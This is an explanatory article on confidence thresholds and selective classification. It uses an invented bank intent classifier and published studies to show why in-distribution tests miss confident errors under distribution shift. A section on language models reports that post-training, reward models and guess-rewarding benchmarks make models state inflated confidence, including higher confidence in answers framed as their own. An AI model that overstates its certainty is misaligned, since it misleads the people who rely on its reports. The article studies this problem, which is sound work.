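# Confident predictions on out-of-domain inputs, and why in-distribution tests of a confidence threshold do not certify them

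## What does a confidence threshold decide, and how is it normally tested?

A confidence threshold is the minimum confidence a model's prediction must have for a system to act on it without review. Cases below the threshold go to a person or to a slower, more expensive model. Researchers study this arrangement as selective classification, selective prediction or classification with a reject option, and they usually test it on data that resemble the training data. On inputs that don't resemble the training data, a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction, and the system then acts on the error.

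A bank might use an assistant to screen typed customer-service requests. The assistant assigns each request one of four intents (the field's word for what the customer wants done): check a balance, make a transfer, pay a bill, or report a lost card. If its confidence is at least 0.9, the bank's software runs the matching procedure. Otherwise, a member of staff reads the request. Suppose a customer writes "please freeze my card while I'm abroad". The bank never set up an intent for temporary freezes, and the assistant picks "lost card" with a confidence of 0.97. The software then cancels the card and posts a new one to the customer's empty house.

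The bank is invented, but the error is ordinary. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging Tasks?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) tested models on 762 customer requests from Dialpad, a call-centre software company. One was JEV, a decision model, which returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. JEV was right on 78.7% of all requests and on 97.1% of those where its confidence was at least 0.9. In 12 of its 14 errors at that confidence, it assigned an intent to a request that had none, although "no intent" was one of its options.

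The fallback can be another model. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) start from a small intent classifier that handles tens of thousands of user interactions a day. They use its confident predictions directly and send uncertain cases to a larger language model, which can declare a request out of scope. The system can then pass that request to a human agent.

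### From scores to a decision

A classifier first computes a raw score for every option, called a logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{K} \exp(z_\ell)}$$

Suppose the freeze request gets logits of 6 for "lost card", 2 for "transfer" and 1 for each of the other two options. The exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 416.3, so the probability of "lost card" is 403.4 divided by 416.3, or about 0.97. Only the differences between logits matter, so subtracting 5 from all four leaves the probabilities unchanged. The probabilities must also add up to one over the listed options, so "none of these" gets no probability unless it is on the list.

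The largest of these probabilities, $\hat p$, is the usual confidence score, and it requires no extra computation. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks in IID, OOD, and Adversarial Settings*, tried several more elaborate scores on 17 language datasets and found none that did consistently and considerably better than $\hat p$.

An acceptance policy compares the score with a threshold $\tau$. If $\hat p \ge \tau$ it accepts the prediction, and otherwise it defers. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, a paper on a family of decision models from Fastino Labs, write out the two numbers that describe such a policy on $N$ test questions. The acceptance rate is the share of predictions that the policy accepts:

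$$A(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau]$$

Accepted error is the share of those accepted predictions that are wrong, where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction and $y_i$ the right answer:

$$E(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau]\;\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i \ne y_i]}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat p_i \ge \tau]}$$

Here are ten invented test requests to the bank, sorted from highest to lowest confidence. Each row's last two columns give the acceptance rate and accepted error if the bank sets the threshold at that row's confidence, accepting that request and all those above it.

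| Request | Predicted intent | Confidence | Right? | Acceptance rate | Accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much is in my savings? | balance | 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| Send 50 to Anna | transfer | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| I left my card in a taxi | lost card | 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| Send the electric company what I owe | transfer | 0.92 | no (bill) | 40% | 25% |
| Pay the water company | bill | 0.88 | yes | 50% | 20% |
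| My card's gone | lost card | 0.81 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| What's left after rent? | balance | 0.74 | yes | 70% | 14% |
| Has Tom's money come in? | transfer | 0.66 | no (balance) | 80% | 25% |
| Settle the gas | bill | 0.55 | yes | 90% | 22% |
| Put the phone bill on my card | lost card | 0.43 | no (bill) | 100% | 30% |

At a threshold of 0.9, the bank accepts four of the ten predictions and one of those four is wrong, so the acceptance rate is 40% and accepted error is 25%. The risk-coverage curve plots accepted error against acceptance rate for every threshold. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error, but not always. Raising the threshold from 0.74 to 0.92 increases accepted error from 14% to 25%, because the bank rejects three correct predictions and still accepts the confident mistake about the electricity.

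The curve is smoother with more data. Allahyar and colleagues report such a curve for their largest GLiDE model at the time, using a sample from a public leaderboard of decision models. Accepting every answer gives an error rate of 18.5%. A threshold of 0.8 keeps 68% of the answers, with an error rate of 5.0%, and a threshold of 0.9 keeps 56%, with an error rate of 2.6%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), use "coverage" for the probability that the system accepts an input, and "selective risk" for the error on the inputs it accepts. In work on prediction sets, where a model returns several candidate answers instead of one, "coverage" means the probability that the set contains the true answer. A system can do well on one kind of coverage and badly on the other. Calling the first "acceptance rate" and the second "set coverage" avoids confusing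 them.

### Where to put the threshold

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes two ways to set up the problem. The first sets a maximum error rate on accepted inputs, then accepts as many inputs as possible within that limit. If the bank tolerates 20% error, its best threshold on the ten requests is 0.74, which accepts seven of them. The second sets a minimum acceptance rate, then makes the error on accepted inputs as small as possible. If the bank wants to automate at least half of its requests, the best threshold also happens to be 0.74.

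The standard reference for an older, cost-based approach is C. K. Chow's paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which describes an optimum rule for rejecting a case and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejection. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based model of the reject option. Chow (1957), writing on machines that recognise characters, had already given rejection its own weight, alongside those for errors and correct answers.

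Suppose a misrouted request costs the bank 10 and a deferred one costs 1 in staff time. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, accepting it costs $10(1-p)$ on average and deferring it costs 1. Accepting costs no more than deferring when $10(1-p) \le 1$, that is, when $p \ge 0.9$. In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the cost of deferring to the cost of an error.

This assumes that $p$ is the real probability of being right, but a softmax output is only an estimate of it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

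### Calibration is not ranking

A model is calibrated on some population of inputs if its confidence matches its accuracy there: of all the predictions with confidence 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. The common measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error. One sorts $N$ predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of predictions $n_b$ in it:

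$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

The bank's ten predictions can be split into two bins at a confidence of 0.9. The top four have an average confidence of 0.96 and an accuracy of 0.75. The other six have an average confidence of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.67. The expected calibration error is 0.09, and nearly all of it comes from the top bin, which holds the predictions the bank acts on.

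A confidence threshold works well when right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones, and good calibration doesn't guarantee this. If a model gives confidence 0.7 to all ten requests and gets seven right, its calibration error is zero, but every possible threshold accepts either all ten or none. A second model might give confidence 0.4 to its seven right answers and 0.3 to its three wrong ones. Its calibration is poor, but a threshold of 0.35 accepts all the right answers and rejects all the wrong ones.

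*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) treats the general case by comparing a model's ranking of its predictions with a perfect one, which puts every correct prediction above every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, a model that is right 70% of the time could accept 70% of inputs and make no errors, whereas the bank's assistant makes one error in seven at that rate. Recalibration that stretches or squeezes the confidence scores without changing their order can't close this gap, because it accepts exactly the same predictions at a given acceptance rate. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax, which can reorder predictions a little when there are more than two classes. In the paper's experiments on images in 100 classes, it clearly cut calibration error but left the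 gap about the same. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the predictions, helped most.

Recalibration is still useful, because someone who sets the threshold from costs, as Chow did, needs confidence scores that match actual accuracy. But a low calibration error doesn't show how often a model is confidently wrong. In the GLiDE comparison, GLiDE V1.2 has a calibration error of 2.0%, and 0.72% of all its answers are wrong with a confidence of at least 0.95. Its rival FlexDM has more than twice the calibration error, 4.4%, but only 0.25% of its answers are such errors, though it may simply give fewer answers with such high confidence. The average calibration error also hides differences between subjects. GLiDE V1.2's is 1.8% on language tasks and 7.5% on knowledge questions, so a customer who sends it mostly knowledge questions gets a worse-calibrated model than the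 overall figure suggests.

### Four ways for the data to change

Calibration and accepted error both depend on the population of requests, which can differ between testing and use. This difference is called distribution shift. If $x$ is a request and $y$ is its correct intent, a shift can be described by which probabilities of $x$ and $y$ change.

In covariate shift, the mix of requests $P(x)$ changes while the right answer for any given request, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, the bank might open its assistant to phone calls and get long, rambling transcripts where it used to get short typed lines. "I've lost my card" still means a lost card, even when it is surrounded by much more text.

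Label-prior shift changes how often each intent comes up, $P(y)$, but not the distribution of requests within each intent, $P(x \mid y)$. After a wave of pickpocketing, lost cards might go from 5% of requests to 40%, though people report them in the same words. An ambiguous message such as "card problem, please help" is then more likely to be about a lost card than before, so the probabilities the model learned are no longer accurate.

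In conditional-outcome shift, the right answer to the same request changes. For example, if the bank moves standing orders from the transfers team to the bills team, "cancel my monthly payment to the landlord" then belongs under "bill". The text is identical, so a model that takes only the text as input cannot detect the change.

The freeze request is an unknown-class input, meaning that its true answer isn't on the list. Any accepted prediction for such an input is wrong, whatever the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the bank's ten-request test has three accepted predictions and no errors. Adding the freeze request, which has a confidence of 0.97, makes one in four accepted predictions wrong. Such inputs are harder to detect when they are similar to the classes on the list. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) compared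 requests unrelated to banking, such as asking for a TV show, with requests for banking services that the system didn't support. The unsupported banking requests got higher confidence than the unrelated ones, and their scores were close to or mixed in with those of requests the system could handle.

In practice the four arrive together. The bank's new phone line would bring different wording, different proportions and some requests that nobody planned for.

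### The usual test

The standard way to test a threshold is a random split. The bank might collect 10,000 past requests, have staff label each with the right intent, shuffle them and split them into three parts. It trains the model on the first part and picks the threshold on the second, the calibration set. It then freezes the model and threshold and measures acceptance rate and accepted error on the third. This procedure is sound for what it measures. The third part played no role in choosing the threshold, so the bank can't inflate its results by tuning to the test. With enough examples, the bank can also attach a certificate, a statement that accepted error stays below some target except with a small stated probability.

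But the shuffle also ensures that the test requests come from the same months, customers and channel as the requests used to set the threshold. A random split can make the parts more like each other than like the requests the system will meet later. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, for which they paid crowd workers to write requests for 150 intents. Because one worker's phrasings resemble each other, they put all of each worker's requests into the same part of the data.

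They also collected 1,200 requests that fit none of the 150 intents, which was less common at the time, and chose each threshold on validation data that included some of these. Their best model, BERT (a language model from 2018), got 96.2% of the in-scope test requests right but assigned nearly half of the out-of-scope ones to an intent. Many other datasets had no out-of-scope requests, so nobody could have measured that second error rate on them. BANKING77, a widely used collection with 77 banking intents, had none until Zhang and colleagues built a version that included them, and a test set split at random from the original has none either. In the Dialpad data, 144 of the 762 requests had no intent. Without them, the test of JEV would have shown two confident errors instead of fourteen.

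## Why do models give confident answers to inputs unlike their training data?

The bank's assistant uses the largest softmax probability as its confidence, without checking whether a request resembles its training data. An unfamiliar request can raise that probability in several ways, which vary with the kind of model, and most proposed fixes address only one of them.

### Softmax compares the answers with each other

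Take a simpler assistant with two intents, "lost card" and "balance". It adds up a weight for each word in the message, with no constant term, to get each logit. With two options, the softmax depends only on the gap $g$ between the logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

Suppose a short message about a card produces a gap of 1 in favour of "lost card". The confidence is 0.73, below the bank's threshold of 0.9, so the bank defers. The customer then sends the same message pasted five times. Every word count is five times as large, so the gap is 5 and the confidence is 0.993, which passes the threshold even though the bank knows no more about what the customer wants. A long phone transcript could have the same effect on this model.

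Better training wouldn't remove the problem. If the four intents of the original assistant are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the ideal probability of "lost card" for a message $x$:

$$P(\text{lost card} \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid \text{lost card})}{\sum_{k} P(x \mid k)}$$

Here $P(x \mid k)$ is the probability that a customer with intent $k$ writes exactly $x$. Suppose one in a billion lost-card customers would write the freeze request, and one in a trillion customers with each of the other three intents would. The ideal confidence in lost-card is then 0.997. The message is very unlikely under every intent, but the division cancels that out and leaves only the ratios between the probabilities. The formula also assumes that the customer has one of the four intents, which is false here.

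Temperature scaling looks like a natural remedy, because dividing the logits by a constant $T$ above 1 shrinks the gaps. The usual choice is the $T$ that gives the right answers in the calibration set the highest probability:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_i}{T}\right)_{y_i}$$

An overconfident model gets a $T$ above 1. With $T = 2$, confidence drops from 0.73 to 0.62 on the single message and from 0.993 to 0.92 on the pasted one, which still ranks higher. With two options, scaling never changes the order of the requests, because confidence after scaling is $1/(1+e^{-|g|/T})$, which rises with $|g|$ for every positive $T$. If the bank accepts the most confident 40% of requests, it accepts the same 40% before and after scaling, including the same errors.

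If the bank keeps its threshold at 0.9 instead, scaling with $T = 2$ makes it accept fewer requests. A request now needs a gap of at least 4.4, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.988 before scaling. The bank could have got the same result without scaling by raising its threshold to 0.988.

With more than two options, changing the temperature can change which request has the higher confidence. Suppose one request has a single close competing option, with a logit 2 below the top one, while another has three competing options, each 3.2 below the top. Their confidences are 0.88 and 0.89 at $T = 1$, but 0.73 and 0.62 at $T = 2$. The swap depends on how many close competing options each request has and how close they are, which may be unrelated to how familiar the request is.

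### Far from the data, ReLU networks approach certainty

The pasted message exploited a linear model. Many neural networks are piecewise linear, and *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this is enough for them, too, to become highly confident on inputs far from their training data.

A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Once it's settled which units in a network are passing and which are at zero, the whole network just multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant. There are finitely many such patterns. The network therefore cuts the space of inputs into finitely many convex regions, and in region $r$ the logits are

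$$f(x) = V^r x + a^r$$

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix $V^r$ has two identical rows, where each row belongs to one class. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{f_\ell(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

As $\alpha$ increases, the input moves outward from $x$ along a straight line. The line can't return to a convex region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit is linear in $\alpha$: the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is that class's row. The logit with the largest slope eventually exceeds the others by a gap that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of its class goes to 1. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two or more classes tie for the largest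 slope. Hein and colleagues consider the condition on the rows very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it.

The result applies to networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units, not to all classifiers. The same paper shows that radial basis function networks lose confidence far from the training data. Their logits depend on the distance to stored training points and fade to zero far from all of them, so with $K$ classes the confidence falls towards $1/K$. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation also prevents the theorem from applying, because it keeps the logits bounded. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use layer normalisation or something close to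 it, so their overconfidence needs another explanation. Bounded logits can still produce high confidence, since a gap of 10 between the logits of two options gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.99995.

The theorem doesn't guarantee high confidence on valid images, because pixel brightness runs only from 0 to 1 and an image can't be moved outward forever. Hein and colleagues took random noise and multiplied it until a network reached 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the median factor was 8.1. When they brought the scaled noise back into the 0-to-1 range, 99.9% of the resulting images got a confidence above 95%, so the effect can also occur in valid images.

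It's a poor explanation of everyday mistakes, though. The same network had an average confidence of 76% on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. Its images are ordinary small photographs with the same range of brightness as the training images.

### Training for low confidence, and a class for everything else

Rescaling the output can't prevent high confidence far from the training data, so Hein and colleagues changed the training. They added noise images to the training data and penalised the network for any confidence on them above an even split between the classes. A stricter version searches near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and penalises the network's confidence on that variant. The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks.

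| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise images added | Worst nearby noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (the trained classes) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other photographs) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, 10% is the lowest possible confidence, so the training worked perfectly on noise. It carried over well to photographed house numbers, without reducing accuracy, but had no effect on CIFAR-100. Similarly, a bank that trained its assistant to doubt random strings of letters shouldn't expect it to doubt the freeze request. The theorem also still held after the training, which raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 but didn't stop the network from reaching that confidence.

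The other popular idea is to add a "none of these" class and train it on examples of other things. Its logit normally changes linearly as the input moves outward, as the other logits do, so it may or may not rise fastest. Rashid and colleagues tested this by setting each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then counting how many far-away images passed. With the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, all the far-away images passed. With a "none" class trained on a pool of 300,000 assorted images, 20% passed on average, and the results varied widely between training runs.

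Their fix is to compute the extra logit from the squares of the network's internal features $h(x)$, with positive weights $w$:

$$z_{\text{none}}(x) = w^\top h(x)^2 + b$$

A logit that grows with the square of a feature eventually exceeds one that grows linearly. With a single feature $h$, suppose the logit for "lost card" is $3h$ and the one for "none" is $0.1h^2$. At $h = 10$ "lost card" leads by 30 to 10, and at $h = 100$ "none" leads by 1,000 to 300. Rashid and colleagues prove that adding the "none" class keeps confidence in the original classes from approaching 1 far from the training data. In their tests on such inputs, no images were accepted on any of five datasets.

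The square made little difference on more realistic inputs. Across six outside test sets, an average of 51.1% of images passed with the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 5.7% with the plain "none" class and 6.0% with the squared one. Nearly all of the reduction came from the examples of other things. Two of the six sets were synthetic noise, so the averages look better than they would on photographs alone.

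A "none" class is therefore worth having if the bank can collect good examples for it. The option alone isn't enough, because JEV had one and it didn't prevent the confident errors on the Dialpad requests.

### Shortcuts, and representations that hold still

Near misses like the freeze request usually have more to do with what the model learned. A shortcut feature accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Suppose nearly everyone in the bank's records who wrote "my card" and asked for something to be done had lost the card. The assistant can then do very well on the records by looking for those two signs and ignoring the rest. "Please freeze my card while I'm abroad" has both signs, so the assistant treats it as a clear case of a lost card. The bank's random split won't expose the problem, because the test requests come from the same records, where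 the shortcut also works.

Shortcuts like this would explain why Zhang and colleagues found higher confidence on unsupported banking requests than on requests for TV shows. The banking requests contain far more of the vocabulary the model relies on. Their comparison didn't isolate the cause, though, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

A related problem lies in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers $h(x)$ that it computes from an input before the last layer. The last layer computes the logits as $Wh(x) + b$, so two inputs with nearly the same representation get nearly the same logits and confidence. The bank wants some of this, since "ive lost my crad" should have nearly the same representation as the correctly spelled version. But a representation that barely changes under small changes to the input may also barely change when those changes matter, or when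 the input has become unreadable. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found that networks pretrained on satellite images had representations that moved less under simulated cloud and noise than those of networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The satellite-pretrained networks still lost just as much information and stayed more overconfident, though the paper calls this evidence correlational.

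The bank can also use an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. If three of five networks give the freeze request 0.99 for "lost card" and the other two give 0.99 for "transfer", the average for "lost card" is about 0.6 and the bank defers. This method relies on the networks disagreeing on inputs that the training data don't settle, so it fails when they have all learned the same shortcut, which is likely if they were all trained on the same records.

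Ensemble members can differ even less if they share a representation. Lehmann and colleagues tested an ensemble of five separately trained last layers on one frozen network, and it couldn't counteract the loss of calibration. That result is little evidence about ensembles of fully separate networks, which take several times as much compute to run.

### Language models give two kinds of confidence

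A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If the bank's prompt labels the intents A to D, the probability of the letter the model chooses serves as a confidence score, but it has the same problem as other scores that compare only the listed answers.

When a model answers in free text, its token probabilities measure how likely that wording is after that prompt. They carry some information about familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the key word of a statement generally got a lower probability in fictional statements than in true ones, and an even lower probability in synthetic statements built to be unfamiliar. But false statements scored about as high as true ones, so a high probability may only mean that the words are familiar.

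The second kind is stated confidence, where the prompt asks how sure the model is and the model writes a figure such as "95%". The model generates this figure as text, so it need not match the token probabilities, and the figures for competing answers can add up to more than 100%. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models about each of the four options in multiple-choice questions, one at a time. When the prompt presented each option as the model's own answer, the average confidences added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method of asking.

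### What training does to a language model's confidence

Language models often start out well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this with a short argument. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat p(x)$ over the training text. Take all the outputs above a certain probability, multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale everything to add up to one. If the model gives those outputs too much or too little probability in total, some $s$ other than 1 lowers the loss. The size of the mismatch, $\delta$, turns out to equal the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$:

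$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so thorough training should leave $\delta$ small. But the loss is an average over the training text, so this argument holds only for that text as a whole. A model could have $\delta = 0$ there and still be overconfident on requests to one particular bank. A small $\delta$ doesn't rule out errors on rare facts either. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

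Companies then post-train their models to follow instructions and hold conversations, which tends to damage calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used exam questions from 57 subjects to compare six models before and after post-training. On average, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, but expected calibration error rose by about 0.16. The error rose in every model, for example from 0.06 to 0.11 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and from 0.06 to 0.42 in the smallest Gemma 3. Most of the increase came from post-training itself, and the chat format added a little.

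One proposed cause is reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training. Earlier work cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that these often score confident answers higher, whether or not the answers are right. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. If a right answer gets one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" get zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating this in the instructions. This applies Chow's cost rule to grading, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points.

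A model also tends to be more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, once as the model's reply and once as part of the user's message. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's reply, depending on how they asked, and 8 to 22 points higher for GPT-5.2. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced stated confidence to components inside models that respond to whichever answer the model has chosen, largely regardless of whether it's correct. The bank can therefore improve its confidence estimates with little effort by putting the assistant's answer into a fresh prompt, as if a customer had suggested it, and asking for the confidence there.

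Reinforcement learning for reasoning can also make a model's confidence less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and an in-distribution test can hide this. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correct answers. On such questions, calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model got more of them right, but it rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six other question sets. Using token probabilities to measure confidence did not solve the problem, because the model had usually settled on its answer while reasoning and so gave the answer's tokens probabilities near 1 when it wrote them.

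Their remedy rewards the stated confidence $q$ as well as the answer. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A wrong answer scores −0.94 at a confidence of 0.97, but only −0.09 at 0.3. Calibration error fell to 0.03 on the trained kind of question but was 0.21 on the other six sets, which is about half the untrained model's error and seven times the in-distribution figure. Confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well in both cases, though not very well in either. Mainly the level of confidence failed to carry over, which makes a threshold fixed in advance less reliable. Separate models that estimate confidence have a similar weakness. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that their gains on familiar tasks didn't reliably extend to code and factual questions.

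### Unfamiliar questions that look ordinary

Stated confidence can be informative. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), the answers that models marked as most certain on Brazilian university entrance exams were right more than 90% of the time. But exam questions resemble the models' training data. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) found the most overconfidence on difficult tests and substantial underconfidence on easy ones.

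Studies of questions that a model cannot answer seem at first to conflict. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that models from four open families stated their highest confidence when asked about plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name or a conference talk that never happened. A right answer had only a 28% to 36% chance of getting a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. A measure based on token probabilities did much better, at 76%. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by contrast, found that the best-calibrated of fifteen models were slightly underconfident on unknowable questions. Models typically treated their answers to these questions as guesses and defaulted to 25% confidence.

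The kind of question probably accounts for much of the difference. The models expressed more doubt when Mason and Anand asked openly unknowable questions, such as what is in the next room. The wording of such a question makes it clear that nobody could answer it from text alone. The question about the made-up syndrome has the same form as thousands of real medical questions. The freeze request is more like the syndrome question, since nothing in its wording indicates that the bank has no procedure for it.

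## How often do confident errors pass the threshold when the data change?

The rate varies. A simulated robot with a fixed threshold accepted wrong objects almost twice as often in new surroundings. A threshold moved from one set of exam questions to another accepted no answers from two language models. Many studies of changed data report only accuracy or calibration error, neither of which determines how many confident errors pass the threshold, so the few studies that measure deferral directly are the most useful.

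### Satellite images under cloud, blur and noise

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 frozen image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial images. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline. They trained a linear layer on top of each encoder to classify scenes in four datasets. They then added simulated cloud, motion blur or sensor noise, each at five severities, to the test images but not to the training or calibration images.

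Average accuracy was 84% on clean images. It fell to 34% at the third severity of cloud and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covers the entire image. Motion blur lowered accuracy less, to 66% and 47% at the same two severities, and sensor noise was worse. Such drops don't have to produce confident errors, because if confidence fell along with accuracy, an acceptance policy would defer most of the damaged images.

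Lehmann and colleagues used the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (excess AURC) to test whether confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones. The area under the curve is the average accepted error over all acceptance rates. For the bank's ten requests, the average over the ten rows is 0.153. A perfect ranking would put the seven correct predictions first, so errors would enter only in the last three rows and the average would be 0.065. The excess is the difference, 0.088.

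Averaged over the encoders, excess AURC rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the third cloud severity and 0.201 at the fifth. These figures are hard to compare directly, because the cost of a bad ranking depends on accuracy. Call the accuracy $a$. If the order is random, accepted error is $1-a$ at every acceptance rate. With a perfect order it is zero until the acceptance rate $c$ reaches $a$, and $1 - a/c$ from then on. The excess area for a random order is therefore

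$$(1-a) - \int_a^1 \left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right) dc = -a \ln a$$

A random ranking would have an excess of 0.15 on clean images (84% accuracy), 0.37 at the third cloud severity (34%) and 0.28 at the fifth (15%). The encoders' excess was about a quarter of the random figure on clean images, half of it at the third severity and 70% at the fifth. These ratios are rough because they use averages over encoders and datasets, but they suggest that the ranking got steadily closer to random as severity increased.

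Rejecting the least confident 10% of images normally raises accuracy on the rest. In the same study, this gain shrank to about zero as the damage increased, and it became slightly negative for a few encoders. Much of the shrinkage comes from the number of errors, because at 15% accuracy even a perfect ranking could gain only 1.7 percentage points by rejecting 10% of the images, compared with 9.3 points at 84% accuracy.

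Lehmann and colleagues also counted the damaged images that a model got wrong with a confidence above 0.9 and whose internal representation had moved by more than the median amount. These made up 9.9% of test images, averaged over 15 encoders. The average was 14% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those pretrained on everyday photographs. The count excludes half of the images by design, so the full share of confident errors may well be higher. If a threshold of 0.9 accepted half of all images, a 9.9% share would mean that at least about 20% of the accepted images were wrong.

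Temperature scaling didn't help. The study fitted the temperature on 400 clean images from each dataset, as a user without damaged examples would have to. At the third cloud severity, the calibration error of the satellite-pretrained encoders went from 0.400 to 0.403. Ovadia and colleagues had already shown in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), which Lehmann and colleagues cite, that temperature scaling frequently fails under even moderate shift.

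The ensemble of five linear layers reduced calibration error somewhat at moderate severity, but not reliably. For the Prithvi encoder, it lowered the error by 0.026 at the third cloud severity and raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. The study also replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, a model that keeps a range of functions consistent with the data instead of choosing one. This roughly halved calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. A user who mostly gets clean images would therefore have worse calibration most of the time and seldom benefit from the improvement under heavy cloud. The lower calibration error also doesn't show that the Gaussian process would defer more of the mistakes.

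Choosing a better encoder in advance is also difficult, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking at the third cloud severity. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.07 for calibration and 0.39 for accuracy.

The damage in these experiments was simulated, and some of it was extreme. An image covered entirely by cloud may have no recoverable answer, but a good confidence score would then be low. Lehmann and colleagues cite *EarthShift*, a benchmark of real changes in place, sensor and time period, on which performance fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent, far less than the simulated loss at the third cloud severity. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders, so a fully fine-tuned network might behave differently.

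### Real changes of place

Evidence from real changes in the data supports the same conclusion, though much of it is about accuracy. Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital system absent from its training data. They conclude that selective classifiers become confidently wrong under such shifts. In their synthetic experiments, the gap between the model's ranking and a perfect one grew as the shift became more severe.

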